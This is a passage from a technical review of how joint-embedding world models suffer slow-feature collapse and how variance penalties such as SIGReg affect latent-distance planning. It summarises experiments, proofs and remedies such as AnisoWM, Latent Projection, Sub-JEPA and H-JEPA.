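Three years before the PLDM paper, its first author and other colleagues gave a simple example of the problem. Sobal and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features*, consider videos in which every frame of an episode contains the same pattern of Gaussian noise, while each new episode has a new pattern. Let the encoder copy D of the noise values into its D coordinates and ignore the rest of the image. Let the predictor return its input unchanged, whatever the action. A loss that combines prediction with VICReg's two penalties then has these values:

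- The prediction loss is zero, because the embedding never changes within an episode.
- The variance penalty is zero if the noise has at least the target standard deviation, because embeddings differ between episodes as much as the noise does.
- The covariance penalty is zero, apart from sampling error in a finite batch, because the noise values are independent.

This embedding has full rank, but it is useless for control because the agent's actions cannot change it. SIGReg, which did not exist in 2022, would not help here. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the copied values already follow SIGReg's target Gaussian.

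InfoNCE has the same flaw when the negatives come from other episodes. If the embedding is Gaussian noise that is fixed within each episode and scaled to length 1, two frames of one episode have identical embeddings, and different episodes spread evenly over the sphere. Wang and Isola proved that, with infinitely many negatives, an embedding with these two properties minimizes the loss.

### The moving-dot experiment

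To test whether training reaches this solution, Sobal and colleagues (2022) generated videos of a dot moving inside a square. Each video has 17 frames of 28 × 28 pixels, and each of its 16 actions gives the dot's displacement to the next frame. They added either random pixel noise or photographs from CIFAR-10 to the background, which either changed at every frame or stayed fixed within a video but differed between videos.

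They trained encoders with 512-coordinate outputs on one million videos, using either VICReg's penalties or SimCLR's loss. They froze each model and trained a linear probe on 300,000 videos to recover the dot's position. The probe's inputs were the embeddings that the predictor computed for all 17 time steps from the first frame and the actions, so it tested the encoder and the predictor together.

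Both models tracked the dot well when the background changed but failed when it was fixed, whether it was random noise or a photograph. A model trained to reconstruct the pixels kept tracking the dot until the noise was more than 1.5 times as bright as the dot. Poor tuning is unlikely to explain the failures, because Sobal and colleagues tried 100 settings for each type and level of noise and repeated the best one with three random seeds.

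The changing background is harmless because its next pattern is unpredictable, so encoding it would raise the prediction loss. Encoding a fixed background adds no such loss because it is perfectly predictable. The random version also has 784 independent pixel values, more than enough to fill 512 coordinates.

But the dot is predictable too, because its next position is its current position plus the action, clipped at the edge of the square. An encoder that recorded both the dot and some of the noise could therefore also have reached a prediction loss close to zero. The two solutions have nearly the same loss, yet training ended at the one without the dot.

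Gulati and Nemenman (2026), in *Contrast encodes inductive bias*, reproduced the failure with SimCLR's loss and showed that it occurs even when the background isn't perfectly still. The probe's error rose steadily with the noise's correlation time, which is how long the noise takes to change, and approached that of random guessing as the noise became fixed. Longer videos did not help with fixed noise, since they only repeat the same pattern more often.

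They also trained a different contrastive model, with a two-dimensional embedding, on real videos of a swinging pendulum. Without added noise, the embeddings formed a ring, and position on the ring corresponded to the pendulum's angle. With fixed noise, the embeddings formed a separate cluster for each video. Within a cluster, the embedding still traced an arc as the pendulum moved, but the arcs of different videos did not line up.

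The arcs affect how to interpret the moving-dot result, because a probe trained across all videos fails if the embedding encodes position differently for each background, even if positions within one video remain distinguishable. An agent usually compares its current view with a goal in the same scene, so the probe's failure may make the harm to goal-reaching look greater than it is.

### Three kinds of content

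The appendix to *H-JEPA* extends the 2022 argument from Gaussian noise to backgrounds in general. It treats each frame as a function of three kinds of content.

| Content | How it changes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Background | Constant within an episode, different between episodes | Room, camera position, lighting |
| Foreground | Depends on the agent's actions and some randomness | Arm, objects it touches |
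| Distractors | Change unpredictably, whatever the agent does | Other people, shadows |

The division depends on predictability as well as motion. A clock or a fan moves, but a model can predict its motion exactly, so nothing in the theory distinguishes it from the background.

An encoder has undergone slow-feature collapse when its output depends only on the background. *H-JEPA* measures how close an encoder is to this state by the share of the embedding's variance that occurs within episodes,

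χ = (average variance within an episode) / (total variance).

Complete slow-feature collapse has χ = 0. On DROID, a set of real robot recordings whose scene, lighting and objects change between episodes, 75% of the variance lay between episodes, so χ was 0.25. On Cube, whose scene barely varies, 28% of the variance lay between episodes. These figures presumably come from models that had not collapsed, because the collapsed DROID models described below have almost all their variance between episodes.

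A large share between episodes can come from differences that are relevant to goals, as well as from the background. For example, two Cube episodes may differ because the arm and the cube spend their time in different places. χ is therefore most useful for comparing models trained on the same data.

### The feasibility proposition

*H-JEPA* proves that no penalty on the distribution of single embeddings can rule out slow-feature collapse. Let R be any such penalty, which may depend on how embeddings are distributed over the whole dataset but not on which embedding follows which. Suppose R is zero for some target distribution μ₀ and no single background has a positive probability of recurring. Then some encoder and predictor make both R and the prediction loss zero, even though the encoder uses only the background.

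The proof constructs them in three steps:

1. Because no background has positive probability, some function U turns the background into a number that is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.
2. Some function Q turns a uniform number into a sample from μ₀. For a one-dimensional Gaussian, Q is the inverse of the cumulative distribution function.
3. The encoder reads the background b from the frame and outputs Q(U(b)). The predictor returns its input.

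The embeddings then have exactly the distribution μ₀, so R is zero. The background doesn't change within an episode, so neither does the embedding, and the prediction loss is zero as well.

VICReg's penalties depend only on variances and covariances, so μ₀ can be any distribution with enough variance in each coordinate and no correlations. Whitening forces the covariance matrix to equal the identity, so μ₀ can be any distribution with that covariance. For SIGReg, μ₀ is the standard Gaussian. Choosing a different target distribution doesn't prevent the collapse, because the construction works for every μ₀. To rule out the collapse, a loss has to depend on how embeddings at different times relate to one another.

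The proposition allows encoders that no network would learn. Suppose the backgrounds differ only in the brightness of a lamp. An encoder can still fill 192 dimensions by writing U(b) as a decimal and distributing its digits in turn among 192 new numbers, which are also uniform and independent. But even a tiny change in brightness would then change almost the whole embedding. A smooth encoder can fill 192 dimensions only if the backgrounds vary in at least 192 ways, as photographs of different rooms probably do.

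### One scene, a dozen scenes and thousands

The proposition does not apply to a single fixed scene. There, an encoder that reads only the background gives every frame the same embedding. This is complete collapse, which both the variance penalty and SIGReg penalize. *H-JEPA* gives this as the reason its simulated tasks with a fixed camera need no inverse-dynamics loss.

A finite set of scenes gives a finite set of embeddings, which cannot follow a Gaussian exactly, but in practice this does little to prevent spread from preserving the wrong content. For example, the embeddings of 193 equally common scenes can sit in 192 dimensions at the corners of a regular simplex, the higher-dimensional counterpart of an equilateral triangle. With the right scale, their covariance matrix is exactly the identity, so both VICReg penalties are zero. SIGReg's average squared gap at t = 1 would be about 0.0004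 for a large batch, compared with 0.155 for complete collapse.

Real datasets can have far more scenes than that. *H-JEPA* trains on 74,530 DROID episodes in batches of 256 clips, so on average a batch contains fewer than one pair of clips from the same episode. A normality test on such a batch would almost never detect that the number of scenes is finite.

A dozen scenes can be enough if the embedding is small. In the corridor of 20 by 2 cells described earlier, a self-predictive learner needed at most twelve dimensions to record both the lane and the position along the corridor. If the walls have one of twelve colours, chosen at random for each episode, the agent never moves from one colour to another, so the transition matrix splits into twelve identical blocks and every eigenvalue occurs twelve times.

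Twelve features therefore have an eigenvalue of 1, and they encode only the wall colour. The slowest wave along the corridor has an eigenvalue of 0.994, so it ranks below all twelve. By the objective of Tang and colleagues, the best twelve-dimensional embedding encodes the wall colour and not the agent's position, even though its effective rank is 11 out of 12.

### The cost of encoding what moves

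The feasibility proposition shows that slow-feature collapse can have zero loss. To compare it with other solutions, *H-JEPA* asks how low the prediction loss can go for a given encoder. The best possible predictor outputs the average next embedding, given the present embedding z_t and the action a_t. Its remaining error is

ℰ = E ‖ z_{t+1} − E[z_{t+1} | z_t, a_t] ‖².

Let ν be the variance of the next embedding that remains even if one knows the complete state of the world and the action. The predictability bound is

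ℰ ≥ ν ≥ 0.

This follows because an embedding contains no more information than the complete state, and having less information cannot lower the average remaining variance. The error ℰ is zero only if the current embedding and the action determine the next embedding.

Suppose a gripped block slips by a random amount at each step, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a coordinate encodes its position with a gain of 1. That coordinate adds at least 0.01 to the prediction loss, while one that encodes the wall colour adds nothing. If both have the right variance, the total loss is lower when the embedding encodes the wall colour instead of the block's position, and no coordinate then represents where the user wants the block.

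The bound can also be loose. An arm with momentum may follow exact physical laws, so ν is zero. But a predictor that works from a single frame still makes errors, because one frame doesn't reveal the arm's speed.

When the action determines the arm's next position and one frame shows its present position, encoding the arm adds no prediction error. The arm and the background are then tied, and the bound does not determine which one the embedding will keep. *H-JEPA* attributes the outcome in such cases to the implicit bias of training. In the moving-dot experiment, which is close to such a tie, the embedding kept the background.

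### Raising the SIGReg weight

*H-JEPA* reports a test on DROID of whether giving SIGReg more weight avoids the problem. The test used five SIGReg weights, with three training runs for each, and no inverse-dynamics loss.

DROID has no simulator, so the test scores each plan by comparing the path it gives the gripper with the path an expert took. A score of 100% means the paths are identical, and 0% is the score for not moving. A separate measure, action sensitivity, is the relative change in the model's predictions when actions from another episode replace the true ones.

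| SIGReg weight | Epoch when plans drop below 0% | Epoch when action sensitivity drops below 0.05 | Best planning score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0000098 | 7 | 13 | −0.6 |
| 0.0000195 | 21 | 20 | 3.4 |
| 0.0000391 | 27 | 26 | 0.6 |
| 0.0000781 | 34 | 39 | 5.9 |
| 0.000156 | 48 | 57 | 8.4 |

A sixteenfold increase in weight delayed the collapse from epoch 7 to epoch 48 but did not prevent it. Action sensitivity fell below 0.05 in all fifteen runs, so the predictor was nearly an identity function. In every run that continued past epoch 50, the within-episode variance share χ ended between 0.008 and 0.016. For comparison, a model with an inverse-dynamics loss had a χ of 0.12 and a planning score of 30.7%.

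At the largest weight, the planning score eventually fell to −81%. This is far worse than not moving, presumably because the planner still chooses actions but its predictions no longer depend on them.

These runs pooled all the frames of a batch into one normality test, which should make slow-feature collapse slightly harder. After collapse, a clip of T frames contributes T copies of one embedding, and the test has fewer distinct points than it counts. *H-JEPA* calculates that this raises the expected loss by

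λ(T − 1)κ,

where λ is the SIGReg weight and κ is the average value of the test statistic on truly Gaussian data, a little above 1. With eight frames per clip and the largest weight in the table, the increase is only about 0.001. If each test instead uses one frame from every clip, as in LeWorldModel, the increase is zero.

The table therefore doesn't show what a much stronger pooled penalty would do. The largest weight in it is about 500 times smaller than the 0.08 in *H-JEPA*'s main DROID model, although the two aren't directly comparable because the frames are grouped differently. At 0.08, with a separate test for each time step, the embedding kept a high effective rank, but without inverse dynamics its plans scored about the same as doing nothing.

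### Permitted or inevitable?

Defenders of spread penalties can reply that the proposition proves only that a bad solution exists, not that training must reach it, since many other encoders may have the same loss. LeWorldModel also shows no such collapse on fixed-camera tasks like Push-T.

Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, give this reply a mathematical basis. They prove that pulling consecutive embeddings together while keeping their distribution Gaussian recovers the world's underlying variables, up to a linear map, under certain conditions. *DSReg* (2026) restates these conditions. The variables are independent standard Gaussians, and each one changes between frames according to

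z⁺ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η,

where η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ is strictly between 0 and 1.

This guarantee rules out the earlier example, in which x and (x² − 1)/√2 filled two dimensions and left no room for y. A coordinate with variance 1 and correlation ρ between frames has a mean squared change of 2(1 − ρ), which is 0.2 for ρ = 0.9. The correlation of (x² − 1)/√2 is ρ², so its mean squared change is 0.38. Replacing it with y reduces that coordinate's contribution to the loss from 0.38 to 0.2, so the best embedding includes y.

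The same calculation shows why the guarantee doesn't apply to backgrounds. If x is a background feature that stays constant within an episode, ρ is exactly 1, so x, (x² − 1)/√2 and every other function of x have a mean squared change of 0. If y is the arm's position and has ρ = 0.9, encoding a second function of the background adds less to the loss than encoding y. Giving the predictor the actions can reduce the amount y adds, but at best only to the same level as the background.

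Experiments on small video games show that tuning can help. *MotionJEPA* (Karmann, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained LeWorldModel on a version of Pong with a fast ball, two bats and a slowly changing scoreboard. Six numbers describe the game, and the embedding has 192 coordinates, so it has room for all six. The paper then used nonlinear probes to recover each part of the game from the embedding. An error of 0 means perfect recovery, and an error of 1 is no better than guessing the average.

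| SIGReg applied to | Hyperparameters | Ball | Bats | Scoreboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch at each time step | default | 0.999 | 1.002 | 0.003 |
| Batch at each time step | tuned | 0.163 | 0.018 | 0.012 |
| Batch and time pooled | default | 0.890 | 0.014 | 0.005 |
| Batch and time pooled | tuned | 0.012 | 0.004 | 0.008 |

With the default settings, the embedding kept only the scoreboard. The scoreboard's few slowly changing numbers can't fill a 192-dimensional Gaussian, so the embedding could not have matched SIGReg's target. Slow features can therefore crowd out fast ones even when the proposition's conditions don't hold.

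After tuning, however, the same loss recovered nearly everything. Karmann and colleagues' results therefore suggest that the collapse in Pong was a matter of hyperparameters, although their paper describes it as a fundamental limitation.

Their other two games are better evidence for their conclusion. In Dino, where a dinosaur has to jump over a cactus, tuned and pooled SIGReg recovered the dinosaur (an error of 0.002) but not the cactus (0.650). In Golf, it left an error of 0.312 for the ball. The player steers the ball to the hole, so its position is the goal. Tuning also requires the designer to know which parts of the image matter and to have labels to check them, whereas spread penalties were attractive because designers didn't have to guess what matters.

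The reply is therefore logically correct, and it holds in fixed scenes and simple games, but not on DROID, where all fifteen runs collapsed. The outcome of training seems to depend mainly on how much static variation the data contain.

### What happens to goals

The variance share χ determines how close two goals in the same scene can be. The DROID embeddings have 384 coordinates. If each has variance 1, as SIGReg requires, two frames from different episodes are typically √(2 × 384) ≈ 28 units apart. Two random frames from the same episode are √χ times as far apart. When χ is 0.01, that distance is about 2.8 units, even though the frames may show the arm in any two of the positions it reached during the episode. The covariance matrix can still be the identity, with an effective rank of the full 384.

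If a designer counts a goal as reached when the latent distance is below a tenth of the typical distance between training frames, the threshold is 2.8 units. Roughly half the frames in an episode would then count as successes for a goal taken from that episode. This is an illustration, and nobody seems to have measured such false successes on a model with slow-feature collapse.

A planner doesn't need a threshold, and small distances alone would not make it rank plans incorrectly. *H-JEPA* points out that the background's contribution cancels when the current state and the goal come from the same episode. If every difference within the scene shrank by the same factor, the order of the candidate plans would stay correct.

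The effects of prediction errors and flickering light don't necessarily shrink with the arm's contribution. Once the predictor stops using the action, every candidate plan also leads to nearly the same predicted embedding. At the largest weight in the DROID test, replacing the actions with those of another episode eventually changed the predictions by only 1.4%, so small errors could easily determine which plan is chosen.

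Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Motion-guided Contrastive Regularization For Latent World Models*, tested the effect on planning more directly. In the Cube task, they replaced everything at least a metre from the camera with a photograph from ImageNet, using a new one for each episode. The robot, cube, actions and physics stayed the same. They then trained LeWorldModel on the original and altered versions with identical hyperparameters.

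On the original task, the embeddings distinguished different arm and cube positions within an episode. With random backgrounds, the embeddings of frames from one episode clustered tightly even when those positions differed greatly. Planning success fell from 74% to 52%.

The clusters come from t-SNE, a method for drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions, which can exaggerate the separation between groups. A success rate of 52% shows that the embedding still distinguished many goals, so the collapse was partial. Photographs could also make the task harder because they are more complex images, but that can't explain the whole drop, since success reached 78% on the same data when Chen and colleagues added a loss that compares frames within an episode. LeWorldModel succeeded only 14% of the time on LIBERO-Object, another set of simulated manipulation tasks, compared with 54% for their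 method.

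## The case for fewer or unequally weighted directions

Even when an embedding uses every direction and encodes only what moves, latent distance can rank the worse of two wrong outcomes as closer to the goal. The distance adds up the errors along all directions, each weighted by the encoder's gain in that direction. Equalizing the variances therefore also sets these weights, which may not be the ones a user wants. The alternative is to weight directions unequally or leave some out of the distance.

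### What equal variance does to errors

Take a linear encoder W with as many outputs as the state has coordinates, and let Σ be the covariance of the states in the training data. Suppose the embedding has the same variance v in every direction and no correlations, so that WΣWᵀ = vI. Multiplying by the inverses of W and Wᵀ gives Σ = vW⁻¹W⁻ᵀ, and inverting both sides gives

WᵀW = vΣ⁻¹.

The squared latent distance for an error e is therefore

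‖We‖² = eᵀWᵀWe = v eᵀΣ⁻¹e.

Kang, Oh and colleagues (2026) state this as a lemma in *Anisotropic Representations Improve Planning in JEPA World Models*. They add that if the user's true cost is eᵀQe, latent distance matches it up to scale only if Q is proportional to Σ⁻¹. With v = 1, this formula made even spread look attractive for the gripper and drawer, where both coordinates had variance 1 and so the weights were equal.

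Suppose two coordinates, measured in the same unit, have variances of 4 and 0.04. If each squared error is divided by the variance of its coordinate, an error of 1 in the first coordinate counts as 1²/4 = 0.25, and an error of 0.2 in the second counts as 0.2²/0.04 = 1. A planner choosing between these two outcomes picks the one with the error of 1, even though that error is five times larger.

If the planner can reach the goal exactly, the weights do no harm, because the cost is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else. They matter when every available plan misses and the planner has to trade an error in one coordinate against an error in another. In a small example by Kang and colleagues, the state ends up with an error of (1, −1) if the agent does nothing, and an action u between −1 and 1 adds u to both coordinates. The true squared error is

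(1 + u)² + (u − 1)² = 2 + 2u²,

so the best action is u = 0. With variances of 4 and 0.04, the latent cost is lowest at u = 0.98. This action nearly removes the second error and almost doubles the first, so the agent ends 1.98 units from the goal instead of 1.41.

A defender of even spread can question what "true error" means here. If one coordinate is in metres and the other in radians, their errors have no natural common scale. Recording the second coordinate in a unit ten times smaller would turn its error of 0.2 into 2, making it the larger of the two. Inverse-covariance weighting gives the same result in any units. A small variance can also indicate that a coordinate needs precision. For example, a plug close to its socket moves little from side to side, but a small sideways error stops it from going in.

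The lemma therefore shows that the weights equal variance gives depend on how the data was collected rather than on the user's goal, but it doesn't show that those weights are bad.

### Better prediction does not fix the weights

The lemma assumes equal variance, so Kang and colleagues also asked whether training with prediction and SIGReg produces it. They analysed a linear encoder and predictor with Gaussian states, actions and process noise (the random part of each transition). With the best predictor, each direction adds to the prediction loss in proportion to its variance in the embedding times the ratio of its noise variance to its state variance. Prediction alone would therefore shrink the noisy directions. As the process noise approaches zero, this effect disappears, and SIGReg moves the embedding towards equal variance.

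In this limit the encoder keeps every direction, the predictor is exact and the prediction loss approaches zero, but the planner can still choose a bad plan. Kang and colleagues construct a control problem that shows this for any state with at least two coordinates and unequal variances. The goal is unreachable, and the regret (the true cost of the chosen plan minus that of the best available plan) stays above zero.

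This result may not hold for a nonlinear encoder, because a Gaussian embedding doesn't determine the encoder's local gains. The earlier encoder that rotates states about the origin is an example. Kang and colleagues therefore trained a small nonlinear network on a two-dimensional system. Actions and noise were equally strong in all directions, but the dynamics spread the states unevenly, and reaching the goals took more than one action.

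When Kang and colleagues reduced the process noise 30-fold, the prediction error fell substantially, but the normalized regret stayed near 0.16 over ten training seeds. This is close to the 0.1607 predicted from inverse-covariance weights, which supports the lemma's explanation in this system. However, they designed the system so that the true cost and the latent cost would favour different outcomes, so the experiment gives no estimate of how often this happens in real tasks.

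### A variance target that training can change

The proposed remedy, AnisoWM, replaces SIGReg's equal variances with a learned target variance for each coordinate. The target variances have a fixed sum, and the largest can be at most κ times the smallest. During training, the method divides each coordinate by its target standard deviation before applying SIGReg's normality test. The planner uses the embedding without this division, so coordinates with larger target variances count for more in the latent cost. Setting κ = 1 gives ordinary SIGReg.

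Training lowers the prediction loss by giving more variance to directions with little relative noise, regardless of the user's goals. Suppose two state coordinates have variances of 4 and 1, and each receives process noise with variance 0.04, so their relative noise is 0.01 and 0.04. If each has a variance of 1 in the embedding, they contribute 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05 to the prediction loss, up to a constant factor. With κ = 2, the variances can become 4/3 and 2/3, which lowers the sum to 0.04.

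In this case the change also improves planning, because it gives more weight to the coordinate that inverse covariance had weighted too little. If the coordinate with the larger variance also has more relative noise, the same rule makes planning worse. The table applies the formulas of Kang and colleagues to their example with one action, with state variances in a 4-to-1 ratio and very small process noise.

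| κ | Regret if the high-variance coordinate has less relative noise | Regret if it has more relative noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (SIGReg) | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 1.21 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.56 |
| 16 | 0.72 | 1.88 |

Even in the favourable case, regret is zero only when κ equals the ratio of the state variances. The remedy leaves more regret than SIGReg if κ exceeds the square of that ratio. A small κ may correct too little. With the earlier variances of 4 and 0.04, κ = 2 removes only about 4% of the regret.

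Kang and colleagues compared AnisoWM with LeWorldModel in four environments, using κ = 2 throughout. They trained each model three times and tested it on 50 pairs of starting states and goals. They also ranked recorded action sequences by each latent cost and counted how often the order of two sequences matched the order of their real outcomes. An uninformative cost would get half of these comparisons right.

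| Environment | Success, LeWorldModel (%) | Success, AnisoWM (%) | Correct order, LeWorldModel (%) | Correct order, AnisoWM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-Room | 87 | 93 | 57.5 | 64.6 |
| Reacher | 86 | 89 | 67.6 | 72.3 |
| Push-T | 96 | 97 | 59.4 | 62.1 |
| Cube | 74 | 79 | 53.7 | 55.3 |

AnisoWM did better in every row, but the differences are small. One pair equals two percentage points in a single run, so a gain of 1 to 6 points is half a pair to three pairs per run. On Cube, the improved cost still ordered outcomes only slightly better than chance.

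It is also unclear whether better weights caused the gains. Each goal is a frame recorded 25 steps after the start in the same trajectory, so some sequence of actions reaches it. The weights matter only because search and prediction are imperfect. The trained embeddings were far from having equal variance in every direction. In Two-Room with κ = 1.25, the 100th largest eigenvalue of the embedding's covariance was 0.9% of the mean eigenvalue. With κ = 16 it was 5.4%, so a looser limit on unevenness made this weak direction stronger.

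Raising κ further gave no consistent benefit. In single runs, the best κ was 16 for Two-Room (94%), 2 for Push-T (98%) and 1.25 for Cube (82%).

### Scoring goals along predictable directions

In *Latent Projection for Latent Planning*, Jang and Ryoo (2026) change only the latent cost, not the trained world model. SIGReg encourages variance in all 192 directions of LeWorldModel's embedding, even if the task has only a few state variables. Jang and Ryoo argue that noise fills the remaining directions, and that differences along them add to the latent cost but are irrelevant to the goal.

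To find the useful directions, they model the change from one embedding z to the next as

z′ = Az + noise.

If SIGReg has reached its target, z and z′ both have the identity matrix I as their covariance. The term Az has covariance AAᵀ, so the noise must have covariance I − AAᵀ. Along a direction that A scales by a factor r, the noise variance is 1 − r², which is about 0.02 for r = 0.99 and 0.75 for r = 0.5. Latent Projection keeps the k directions with the least noise and measures the distance to the latent goal only along those.

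The noise accumulates with each step, and for a general matrix A the least noisy directions depend on the number of steps. Jang and Ryoo avoid this by requiring A to be a normal matrix (AAᵀ = AᵀA). Such a matrix acts independently on a set of lines, which it scales, and planes, which it rotates and scales. After t steps, the noise variance along a direction with scaling factor r is 1 − r²ᵗ, so the order of the directions from least to most noisy stays the same.

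They fitted A to recorded transitions without using the actions. They then planned with several values of k between 2 and 192 on validation tasks and kept the most successful one.

The gains were largest in two-dimensional navigation with goals 50 steps away. Success rose from 60.0% to 96.7% on Two-Room, from 42.0% to 96.7% in a U-shaped maze, and by 15.3 points in a larger maze. Each result averages three fits of A to the same trained world model, tested on 50 tasks, so the reported spread doesn't include variation from retraining the world model.

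As a control, Jang and Ryoo projected the embedding onto random directions. This gave no comparable gain in navigation at any k, probably because a random projection keeps signal and noise in roughly their original proportions. The improvement in navigation therefore depends on which directions the cost uses, not just on how many. Selecting the directions with the most variance also did worse, by 13.1 points on average across six tasks with distant goals. This is unsurprising because SIGReg pushes all the variances toward the same value.

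The constraints on A also affect success. When A was unconstrained, success reached 82.0% on Two-Room and stayed at 42.0% in the U-shaped maze. A network trained to estimate the number of steps between two embeddings did about as well as Latent Projection, averaging 1.7 points higher on the distant goals.

A comparison by Jang and Ryoo suggests that a penalty that spreads the embedding can still help during training, even if the planner should later ignore many of the directions. They also trained Two-Room models with other protections against collapse, though only one model of each kind. With a penalty that targets a sparse, non-Gaussian distribution, the projection raised success from 58.0% to 94.7%. With only a stop-gradient, the projection left success at 52.0%.

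Latent Projection did not help on the other three tasks. Push-T needed all 192 directions, and on Reacher and Cube the method did no better than the random control. Jang and Ryoo tested how well a linear readout could recover the state from the selected directions. On Push-T, 32 directions explained between 41% and 86% of the variance in each state variable, so the information was spread too widely for a small projection to capture. On Reacher, eight directions explained at least 95% of the variance in every joint-angle variable, yet success did not improve, so the latent cost was probably not what limited planning there. A projection also can't correct errors in the predictor.

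### Penalties in smaller subspaces

*Sub-JEPA* (Zhao, Nie and colleagues, 2026) loosens the training penalty instead of changing the planner's cost. Before training, the method chooses K random subspaces of the 192-dimensional embedding, each with about 192/K dimensions. It then applies SIGReg's normality test within each subspace separately, so no test checks how different subspaces relate to one another.

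This allows much more redundancy than the original penalty. With K = 32, each subspace has six dimensions. An embedding could repeat the same six independent Gaussian variables in every subspace and pass all 32 tests with a rank of only six. The subspace penalty therefore guarantees about six directions, and the prediction loss determines how many more the embedding uses.

Zhao and colleagues trained LeWorldModel and Sub-JEPA with six seeds each.

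| Environment | K | LeWorldModel (%) | Sub-JEPA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-Room | 32 | 84.3 | 95.0 |
| Reacher | 32 | 82.7 | 84.0 |
| Push-T | 16 | 84.7 | 89.0 |
| Cube | 32 | 67.3 | 76.3 |

The standard deviations were between about 3 and 7 points, so the gain on Reacher could easily be due to chance. The gains on Two-Room and Cube are more convincing, and the embedding's effective rank fell most in those two environments.

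Success on Push-T depends heavily on K, dropping to 28.0% with K = 32 and to 9.0% with K = 64. Zhao and colleagues suggest that normality tests become unreliable in very small subspaces. The weaker guarantee against collapse is another possible cause. Even at its better setting, Sub-JEPA made the block's angle slightly harder to recover with a linear readout, with a correlation of 0.884 against 0.902 for LeWorldModel, though a nonlinear readout showed no loss.

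Comparisons between papers need care. LeWorldModel reached 96% on Push-T in Kang and colleagues' experiments but only 84.7% here, a larger difference than most of the gains either paper reports for its own method.

### Measuring distance at a higher level

*H-JEPA* includes a more controlled test, which changes only the space in which the planner measures distance. The system stacks several world models. Each level encodes the embedding from the level below and, in most of the simulated tasks, predicts twice as far ahead per step.

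In Visual AntMaze, a four-legged robot walks through a maze. Its legs swing many times faster than its body moves along the corridors, so their pose is hard to predict far ahead. Probes recovered the pose less accurately at each higher level, while the robot's position remained easy to recover.

In the test, the planner used only the bottom-level predictor. The upper encoders transformed the predicted embedding and the latent goal, and the planner then measured the distance between the results. A separately trained single-level model succeeded 18.0% of the time.

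| Levels in the model | Bottom-level planning with the best upper-level cost (%) | Full hierarchical planning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31.3 | 39.3 |
| 3 | 22.0 | 73.3 |
| 4 | 26.7 | 63.3 |

In each model, at least one upper-level cost did better than the bottom-level distance. Maps of the latent cost suggest this was because the bottom-level distance gave the planner little guidance. The distance to a chosen point was almost the same everywhere except close to that point, whereas at higher levels it rose smoothly along the corridors.

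The cost alone accounted for a larger share of the improvement with two levels than with three. With two levels, bottom-level planning with an upper-level cost produced more than half of the rise from 18.0% to 39.3%. With three levels, the same method reached only 22.0%, and its error bars overlapped those of the single-level model. Most of the rise to 73.3% required the upper levels to divide the route into subgoals as well.

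Upper-level costs gave no clear benefit on Push-T or Cube. The parts of those scenes change at more similar speeds, so the upper levels discarded little. Dropping directions seems to help when the unwanted detail changes much faster than whatever defines the goal, as when an ant only has to reach a location.

### Goals that a projection erases

Suppose a user gives the AntMaze robot a picture of the ant crouching at the end of a corridor as its goal. If the embedding has lost the leg pose, an ant standing at that spot gets almost the same latent cost as one crouching there. This is correct if the user cares only about location, but if the user wants the pose, it is a false success, like the drawer in the wrong position. The same picture can express either goal, and a fixed projection has to treat both the same way.

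Jang and Ryoo's readouts from Cube show a similar loss. The table gives the share of variance that a linear readout explained from 32 directions and from 128.

| State variable | 32 predictable directions | 32 random directions | 128 predictable directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube's horizontal position (two coordinates) | 0.96 and 0.97 | 0.31 and 0.23 | 0.99 and 0.99 |
| Cube's height | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.95 |
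| Gripper opening | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.91 |

With 32 predictable directions, the planner would probably treat a cube on the table and a cube held above the same spot as almost identical. A random projection of the same size retains more information about the cube's height. The linear readout could miss information about height that is encoded nonlinearly, but the goal of lifting the cube would still have little effect on the latent cost.

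The way Jang and Ryoo fit A may be responsible. Whether the cube rises depends on what the arm does, but A predicts the next embedding without taking the action as input. A variable that the agent can change quickly and at will then looks like noise. For the same reason, a learner that didn't receive the action ranked the corridor's lane behind ten features that the action didn't affect.

A background that stays constant within an episode is perfectly predictable, so Latent Projection would keep the directions that encode it, and AnisoWM would tend to give them a larger variance. Neither paper tests scenes whose backgrounds change between episodes.

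Choosing k by planning success doesn't protect against erased goals, because validation can detect only the losses that affect the validation tasks. A designer who tunes k on location goals will see no drop in planning success when the embedding loses the leg pose.

Park and colleagues offer a way to decide what a goal representation may drop, with their criteria of sufficiency (it must still allow an optimal policy for every goal) and noise invariance (it must ignore how an image shows the state). They show that both criteria hold if one represents a goal g by its temporal distance from every possible state,

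φ^∨(g) = the function that assigns d*(s, g) to each state s.

In a deterministic environment, d*(s, g) is the length of the shortest path from s to g. The representation gives different goals different representations. If g₁ and g₂ had the same one, the distance from g₁ to g₂ would equal the distance from g₁ to itself, which is 0, so they would be the same goal. The representation is also invariant to noise because path lengths depend on the underlying state, not on how a particular image shows it.

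By these criteria, an embedding without leg pose is insufficient if every state can be a goal. Legs take time to move, so two poses at the same spot are a non-zero temporal distance apart. But pose can have little effect on that distance when the robot is far away. If the robot needs 300 steps to reach the right corridor and 5 to change its pose, the distance depends mainly on the route until it arrives, and then only on the pose. This supports weighting the directions unequally while keeping all of them.

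The remedies also differ in how much information they risk losing. With κ = 2, AnisoWM's target allows one direction's standard deviation to be at most √2 ≈ 1.4 times another's, which is too small a difference to erase any direction, although the trained embedding may not match the target. Latent Projection and H-JEPA's upper-level costs can remove a direction from the comparison completely, but the original embedding is still available. A designer could score pose goals at the bottom level and location goals at a higher one, provided the user indicates which kind of goal the picture represents. Sub-JEPA changes the encoder, so if training drops a direction, the planner has no fuller embedding to use instead.

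The version of temporal distance that Park and colleagues use in practice has weaker guarantees than the one in their theorems. They train two networks so that the inner product ψ(s)ᵀφ(g) approximates a transformed temporal distance, then give φ(g) to the policy as its goal. One such transform is γᵈ, where d is the distance and γ is a discount factor just below 1. With γ = 0.99, two poses at the same spot that are 300 and 305 steps away have values of 0.049 and 0.047, so they are nearly indistinguishable from far away. At the spot itself, the right pose has a value of 1 and a pose 5 steps away has a value of 0.95. The network therefore learns about pose mainly from training examples that start close to the goal, and it could still lose pose if the dataset has few such examples. Park and colleagues report better goal-reaching across 20 simulated locomotion and manipulation tasks.

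## Does a higher rank make the agent reach the right goal

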